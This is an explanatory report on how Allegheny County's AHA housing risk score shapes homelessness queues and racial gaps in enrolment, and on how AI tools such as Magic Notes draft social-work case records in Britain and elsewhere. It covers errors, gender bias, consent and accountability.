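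HUD's 2025 funding notices never took effect because courts blocked them and HUD withdrew them, according to the City of Long Beach's *Summary of FY 2026 CoC Competition and YDHP Grants NOFO* (2026). On 1 June 2026, HUD issued another notice, which reserved $1.3 billion for new projects and gave priority to transitional housing and services. NACo's *HUD releases funding opportunity for Continuum of Care Program* reports that a judge struck this notice down on 7 August and an appeals court let HUD proceed temporarily on 16 September. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Win in Lawsuit Blocking Trump Administration’s Latest Attempt* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a federal court in Rhode Island struck down key changes on 20 November that would have moved money away from permanent supportive housing.

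HUD kept coordinated entry on the list of projects it would fund. A new rule in Congress's 2026 spending act affects the ranking by letting communities give preference to elderly people. The National Alliance to End Homelessness' *FY2026 Continuum of Care Competition NOFO Information* (2026) points out that HUD's notice defines elderly as 55 and over in one place and 62 and over elsewhere. A community that adopted the preference would have to decide whether a 58-year-old qualified.

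### Allegheny's housing score

The Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) replaced the VI-SPDAT in Allegheny County in August 2020. It uses county records instead of an interview. Three models estimate the chance that, in the next 12 months, a person will:

- spend time in jail
- enter hospital for a mental health or substance use problem, paid for by Medicaid
- make at least four emergency room visits, also paid for by Medicaid

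Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The tool groups these scores into bands, adds the results, and converts the total into a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk.

The records contain little about some people, so the county also has an alternative survey, the Alt-AHA, made up of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted risk. Workers must use it if the county has held a person's identification record for less than 90 days, or if the person arrived within the last 90 days, has not lived in the county consistently, or is fleeing domestic violence. They can use it in other cases but must record why. If a person has both scores, the higher one counts.

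Suppose a man who has lived in Pittsburgh all his life has an AHA score of 7. A woman who arrived six weeks ago has almost no local records and scores 2. The worker has to give her the survey, and she scores 8, so she goes ahead of him. If she had been more guarded in the interview and scored 4, she would have stayed behind him. The interview determined their order without anyone overriding a score.

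The man might also have scored 8 or 9 on the survey, but he will probably never take it, and a second score can only help. If every score from 1 to 10 were equally likely and the two assessments were unrelated, a person with one score would have a 20% chance of a 9 or 10, and a person with two would have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores among clients who had both. That is unsurprising for clients whose records are nearly empty, and the survey is the better guide for them. The advantage of a second score is harder to justify for clients whose records are more complete.

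Workers have less freedom to use the survey than the written rules suggest. Kuo and colleagues interviewed four county workers, five service providers and twelve people who were or had been homeless. They gave the tool a pseudonym, but their description matches the AHA. One worker said that you could run the alternative if you disagreed with a score, "and we're really not supposed to do that".

In rare cases, workers can ask the county to prioritise someone whom neither score describes properly. The same worker had done this for a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only 3. The request took a lot of effort, so a client's chances may depend on having a worker with the time and determination to make one. Staff also had to make their case without knowing how the score worked, because the developers had told the staff's supervisor not to ask "what's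 in the sausage".

### Why the racial gap did not shrink

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of Black and white single adults from January 2018 to March 2022. About two thirds were from before the AHA launched, so the researchers calculated the scores those clients would have had. They also checked whether a housing provider later enrolled each client. Enrolment brings a case manager and help with housing, but not necessarily a home.

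Decisions followed the new score much more closely once it was in use. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × (score × after) + …

where *p* is the chance of enrolment and "after" is 1 once the AHA was in use and 0 before. They estimated *b* at about zero, so the AHA score had no clear link with enrolment before the launch, after adjusting for eligibility and other facts. They estimated *c* at 0.31. After the launch, one extra point was enough to raise a 20% chance of enrolment to about 25%.

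Since Black and white clients had similar AHA scores, the county might have expected the racial gap in service to narrow. It did not:

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, before the AHA | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took the alternative survey | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those assessed by the survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |
| Chronically homeless, after | 35.4% | 38.6% |
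| Veterans, after | 7.8% | 6.4% |

White clients were about twice as likely to take the survey, partly because the county had less data on them. Workers also cited white clients' low use of services, which is not one of the four situations that require the survey. They may have been right to look further, since, as a county worker told Kuo and colleagues, "the lack of engaging in a service is not a lack of need". But their decision to do so gave more white clients a second chance at a high score.

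White clients took the survey more often than Black clients, but that explains only part of the gap. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that if both groups had taken it at the Black clients' rate, and nothing else had changed, the gap would have been 2.7 points instead of 3.8. The difference in enrollment after the survey mattered more, since providers enrolled white clients from this group at twice the rate of Black clients.

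Eligibility rules probably account for some of that difference. Chronic homelessness can give a person priority, as can a disability or military service for some programmes. White clients were more often chronically homeless or disabled, while Black clients were more often veterans. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics, the racial difference among survey clients hardly shrank, but it was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise. Only 399 people took the survey, too few to show how much of the difference the rules explain.

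The study also doesn't prove that the new score had no effect on the gap. Among clients with AHA scores of 9 or 10, the raw figures suggest that an earlier gap closed, but the regression did not confirm this. The pandemic also changed housing policy shortly before the launch. Rhema Vaithianathan led the AHA's development and co-wrote the study, though its main result is not very favorable to the tool.

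### Between the list and the front door

A high place on the list doesn't help a client whom staff can't find. In Allegheny, staff contact clients for an update every 45 days and take those they can't reach off the list, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. With about eight checks a year, a client whom staff have a 97% chance of reaching each time has a 78% chance of still being on the list after a year. If the chance of reaching them each time is 90%, that falls to 43%. A worker who tries a second phone number or visits a camp can therefore greatly improve a client's chance of staying on the list without changing the score.

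The people ranked highest may be the hardest to keep in touch with. The AHA gives high scores to people who are likely to go to jail or a psychiatric hospital, and Cheng and colleagues note that clients sometimes can't accept a housing offer because they are already in jail or the hospital. Paperwork is another obstacle. A formerly homeless participant found it "weird that you got to prove that you're homeless", since most people in that position were in no state to prove anything.

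In many communities, agencies also hold case conferences, where they discuss people near the top of the list and match them to vacancies. OrgCode says it meant the VI-SPDAT score to be one piece of information in such matching. At a conference, agencies can consider facts that no score includes, such as a violent former partner living near the vacant flat. Conferences also favour clients whose caseworkers attend and argue well.

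Providers make choices too. In Allegheny they ask for a referral when they have a vacancy and the capacity to take someone on. Some people with a score of 10 were correctly given priority but got the wrong kind of help. County workers told Kuo and colleagues that these people went to rapid rehousing because more places were available there, and that some had traumatic experiences in programmes with too little support.

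HUD's June 2026 notice would have given providers a reason to prefer clients who were easier to help. It rewarded communities for moving people into unsubsidised housing and raising their income from work. HUD's *FY 2026 Continuum of Care Competition and Youth Homelessness Demonstration Program Grants* (2026) defines self-sufficiency as meeting basic needs "without public or private assistance". The people coordinated entry prioritises are among the least likely to achieve that. Polish labour offices faced a similar incentive.

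### Why this is not like overriding a hotline score

An Allegheny hotline supervisor who disagrees with an AFST score can make the opposite decision and write down why, but a housing worker has no equivalent power. Cheng and colleagues report that strict eligibility rules limit housing workers' ability to change a client's place on the list, whereas child maltreatment screening allows much wider discretion. Housing workers have most of their influence before the score is final and after the list exists.

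Moving one person up a queue also moves others down. If there are ten places and a worker's request lifts a client from fifteenth to fifth, the person who was tenth no longer gets one. The worker has probably never met that person and has no way to compare the two. By contrast, a hotline supervisor who screens in one more family uses some of an investigator's time but does not automatically close another family's case.

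Parents have reason to fear a high AFST score, but a high housing score brings help, so a homeless person and a sympathetic worker both have reason to raise it. Neither has reason to report that a score is too high, and because the higher score counts, the alternative survey can never bring it down.

As with the Polish profiles, counting overrides doesn't measure discretion. About 18% of clients took the alternative survey after the launch, but the rules required many of those surveys. Overrides also don't include cases like the woman who kept quiet in her interview or the man who dropped off the list because nobody could find him. To track those cases, an agency would have to record why each person left the list or missed a vacancy, and compare the reasons across workers, providers and racial groups.

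## What changes when AI drafts the case record?

When AI drafts a case record, the social worker has to notice what the finished-looking text has left out, softened or invented, rather than decide whether to override a score. Many workers say the tools save them time and let them pay more attention to families. It is unclear how often workers miss mistakes that then enter the file. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, and much of it concerns older or disabled adults, not children.

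### From a recorded visit to an official note

The best-known tool in British social work is Magic Notes, which the social enterprise Beam first built for its own caseworkers. Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, an official transparency record from December 2025, sets out how the council's adult social care staff use it:

1. The worker gets verbal consent and records the conversation on a council device.
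2. A speech recognition model turns the audio into a transcript.
3. A large language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a draft summary.
4. The worker checks the draft and corrects it.
5. The worker pastes the result into the council's case management system, where it becomes the official case note.

Care plans, assessments and later decisions then rest on that note. Beam deletes the recording, transcript and draft within 120 days. If a family disputes the note a year later, nobody can see what the worker changed in the draft, and nobody can check the note against what people said unless the worker saved the transcript to the file. Allegheny County can count how often supervisors override the AFST's high-risk default, but a council that keeps only final notes has no similar record of its workers' corrections.

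### How many councils use it

Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) says the company works with over 100, and its website now puts the figure at over 130. Social Enterprise UK's *Public backs use of Beam’s AI tool in social care* reports 65,000 practitioners in more than 200 organisations, including health and employment services. These are the supplier's own counts, and they don't show how many people use the tool regularly. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland trained 1,100 staff but has about 300 regular users, because staff had to take the training but could choose whether to use the tool.

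The best independent figures are in the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children’s social care* (2026), a survey that 110 of England's 151 responsible authorities answered in November 2025. Of these, 87 used AI in children's services, and 53% of those 87 (about 46 councils) used Magic Notes. Microsoft Copilot was more common, at 95%, but it comes with standard office software, so many staff may use it for emails rather than case notes. Councils are also trying other products. Suffolk County Council's *Freedom of Information* response lists pilots of both Magic Notes and a rival called Formflow, and the government has built its own tool, Minute.

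### How much time does it save?

The government's main example is an adult social care pilot in Swindon. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports a 63% cut in administrative time. Staff took 1.5 hours to write up an assessment instead of 4, which is also a 63% cut, so the headline figure may describe only that task.

The assessment conversation also shrank, from 90 minutes to 30. The government counts this as a saving, but it fits badly with the promise of more time with people. Some of the lost time may have been pauses for note-taking. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, said staff used to lose 30% to 40% of some complex meetings that way. Removing pauses on that scale would cut a 90-minute conversation to about an hour. The other half hour may have been small talk, or time when someone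 would have raised a problem that wasn't on the form.

At a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week in a pilot with one adult protection team, based on staff reports and other data. Once the tool has been in full use for a year, the council plans to repeat its earlier study of how children's social workers spend their time. That will be a better test of the time saved than users' own estimates.

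Suppliers make larger claims. Beam advertises that its tool halves administration and saves more than a day each week. In an article on the website of techUK (2025), a trade association, Beam cites an independent study at one council that projected savings of £23.30 for every £1 spent. The projection covers 700 staff over five years, and most of the savings are the value of workers' time. The council would get the money back only by spending less on staff or giving each worker more cases. Morgan has ruled out using the tool to cut costs, but a team leader elsewhere told researchers that higher caseloads could follow.

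The researchers were from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care, they interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers who used the tools, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. A few saved no time because they checked every line.

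A worker who spends less time checking AI drafts appears to save more time. Councils' evaluations have mostly measured efficiency rather than the quality of the records, and a council that compares only hours would rate the workers who check least as the most successful.

### What workers gain

The benefits of AI drafting matter even if it saves less time than advertised. According to Parker, social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support. Interviewees told the Ada researchers that they could look at a family instead of a laptop, and some were working normal hours for the first time in years. One used the extra time to message children about ordinary things, such as how school had gone, in addition to the contact the law required.

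Fuller notes could also help the children later. Adults who grew up in care sometimes ask to read their files, and Morgan thinks they will find a more detailed account of their early lives. But a longer note is better only if the added details are true and relevant.

### What goes wrong in the drafts

One social worker told the Ada researchers about a draft that recorded signs of suicidal thinking, although nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names. Some included the weather or somebody's pets, when the important fact was that a child's parents were arguing intensely at home. One worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

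These are interviewees' accounts, so they show what can happen but not how often. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026), a small study in Austrian nursing homes, gives a rough idea of how common lesser faults might be. Its prototype summarised 40 real conversations between care workers and residents. Every summary contained useful information, but also something inaccurate or irrelevant. A commercial product may do better, but reviewing a draft should still be more than a formality.

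Newcastle City Council relies partly on Beam's report that its transcripts are 98% accurate. If that means 98% of words, an hour's conversation of 9,000 words would contain about 180 errors. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse what a child said. The council recognises that people with strong accents or unusual speech are more likely to be misrepresented. The 98% also covers only the transcript, and the language model can still omit or distort a sentence that the speech model transcribed correctly.

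Healthcare has similar problems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found such errors, and that none of the 27 tools in use is regulated as a medical device.

### The doll in the court report

A child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT, a general chatbot, while drafting a report for the Children's Court about whether a young child was safe at home. The father had reportedly used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The report cited the doll as evidence that the parents were supporting the child's development with "age-appropriate toys".

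In September 2024, the state's information commissioner published an investigation that found the report had understated the risk to the child, although this did not change the outcome in court. The worker had also sent sensitive details about the family to OpenAI, outside the department's control. The commissioner ordered the department to ban child protection staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to block access to them.

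The ban dealt with the privacy breach and removed one source of error, but a department-approved tool could have made the same mistake about the doll. The doll was real and the sentence about it sounded like ordinary professional writing, so a reader who didn't know the case would have had no reason to question it. Only someone who knew what the father had reportedly done with the doll could see that the sentence was wrong, and it was the worker's job to make that connection.

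### When the same notes describe a man or a woman

Some distortions are invisible even to a worker who knows the case well. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for gender bias using real descriptions of 617 older people's needs from a London council. He made a second version of each description that changed only the person's gender, then had four language models summarise both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Because the facts were the same, any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the models.

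Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences in wording or themes. Google's Gemma was more direct about men's health problems:

| Described as a man | Described as a woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |

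These are some of the starker examples, and the average difference was modest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman whose summary mentions only "complications" could wait longer or get less help. Rickman did not test whether care managers would decide differently after reading the summaries.

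He also checked whether the models had invented diagnoses by searching for 54 medical terms, and found only 18 that did not appear in the original notes. Gemma's differences therefore came mainly from leaving things out of women's summaries. This differs from the invented suicidal thinking in the Ada interviews, but the tasks also differed. Rickman's models condensed tidy written notes of up to 500 words, while a transcription tool has to make sense of a long, untidy conversation.

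The study can't show whether today's products have the same bias, because both of the newer models date from 2024 and neither is the one Newcastle lists for Magic Notes. But it found that two models of similar size and age can differ greatly, so a council needs to know how its own tool behaves. Parker says councils have no detailed evidence comparing products on bias or accuracy.

A worker can't fill that gap by checking more carefully, because she sees only the summary of Mrs Smith and not the one the tool would have written for Mr Smith. If she reads that Mrs Smith has "health complications", she may well leave the phrase in because it is true.

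### Why it is hard to check a draft

In the Ada interviews, some workers checked drafts line by line, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the text into the system. Nobody reported leaving AI errors in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records.

Workers can honestly believe this because they remember the mistakes they catch and rarely hear about the ones they miss. Suppose one draft in 20 contains a serious error, and a worker spots 80% of these errors. In a year of 200 visits, she will get ten drafts with serious errors. She will correct eight, which will make her feel careful, and put the other two in families' files without knowing it.

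Allegheny's screeners could make up for faulty AFST scores because they could quickly look up the correct records. A social worker can check an AI draft against the recording, but replaying an hour's visit takes an hour, so in practice most will compare the draft with their memory. Memory works for catching an invented remark about suicide, which stands out. It is less reliable for catching an omission, because the worker has to remember something that is not on the page, perhaps several days and a dozen visits later, and automation bias makes the omission even harder to notice.

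The recording also leaves out whatever nobody said aloud. Suppose a worker visits an eight-year-old boy, who stops talking when his stepfather comes into the room and starts again when the stepfather leaves. The microphone picks up a pause, and the draft reads that the boy "spoke about school and football". Every word is accurate, but the most important observation of the visit is missing. If the worker had written the note from scratch, she would probably have begun with that observation.

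### Writing as thinking

This example also illustrates the main professional objection to the tools, which is that writing is part of forming a judgement. To describe the boy's silence, the worker has to decide whether he seemed shy, bored or afraid, and what she saw that supports her view. A draft lets her skip that step, so she may correct every mistake in it without having worked out what she thinks.

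The evidence on how AI drafting changes case records is mixed. For *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) worked with 51 practitioners at two social service agencies in Southeast Asia. They held workshops with 27, built a prototype using GPT-4, and asked the other 24 to try it on anonymised cases. The prototype could turn rough notes into a formal report, and it could also assess a client's risks and suggest a plan.

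Several workers said they could "copy and paste" the reports, but others said the drafts made them think harder. One worker found things to look into that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and a senior worker said the tool's analysis was "expanding my perspective". New staff liked having somewhere to start. Some senior staff worried that juniors would rely on the tool and never learn to analyse a case themselves.

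A draft is probably most useful to someone who already has a view to compare it with. The sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes, too short to show how years of use affect a worker's skills. As a precaution, workers could take a minute or two to write down their main concerns before opening the draft, which would give them a list to check it against for omissions.

### Consent

Newcastle's staff must stop recording and delete the audio if anyone objects, and the council promises that refusing will not affect a person's care. That promise may reassure adults who ask for help, but parents under investigation may not feel free to refuse the person assessing them. Some social workers told the Ada researchers that children were uneasy about the device because it reminded them of police interviews. Others said they would not use it with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia.

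People seem to accept the tools on one main condition. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) gave English carers one of three versions of a story about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In the other two, an AI tool drafted a summary, but only one mentioned that the social worker checked it.

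When the story didn't mention a social worker checking the summary, carers' ratings fell on almost every measure of fairness. When it did, they rated the process higher than handwritten notes for transparency and for gathering enough information, but lower for privacy and for treating someone as a person and not just a case. The carers were judging a story that said only that a social worker had checked the summary, and they might have been less reassured if it had described a two-minute skim.

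### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Until recently, British social workers relied mostly on local rules for using AI. In the Local Government Association's survey, 74% of councils had guidance for staff on using AI, but only 4% had an AI strategy specific to children's services. Some councils forbid transcription tools in statutory (legally required) work, while Dumfries and Galloway uses Magic Notes in child planning meetings. Some police forces ban transcription tools from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy.

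On 20 November 2026 the government published the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory national guidance for children's and adults' services in England. The government says the guidance sets out principles on accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and hopes it will make practice more consistent.

Councils generally hold the individual worker responsible for the record. Newcastle's staff must treat an AI draft as unfinished until they have reviewed it thoroughly. Dumfries and Galloway requires its staff to edit every note and take ownership of it, in line with the Scottish regulator's code of conduct. Isabelle Trowler, England's chief social worker for children, puts more emphasis on employers, who she says "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use".

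Having workers check AI drafts isn't enough. A social worker can fairly be held responsible for a false statement about a visit she made, but not for a bias that shows up only across thousands of summaries, or for skipping checks that her caseload leaves no time for.

Courts also need to know how a record was written. Oliver Bruff, one of the Ada researchers, asked how much weight AI-drafted records should carry in court compared with manual ones, and wants decision-makers to be able to identify the AI-drafted ones more easily. Some quality checks may make that harder. Managers in Dumfries and Galloway make sure that records are personal to the family and don't look AI-written. That may improve the writing, but it also removes a clue that could lead a judge or a parent's lawyer to ask how carefully anyone had checked the note. Recording in the file that a tool produced the first draft would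 solve this.

Councils could also test the tools themselves. Before buying one, a council could repeat Rickman's experiment with it, changing the person's race or disability as well as gender. After buying it, the council could estimate how many errors workers miss by having a second person compare a random sample of final notes with the recordings before Beam deletes them. Families would have to agree to another person hearing their conversations.
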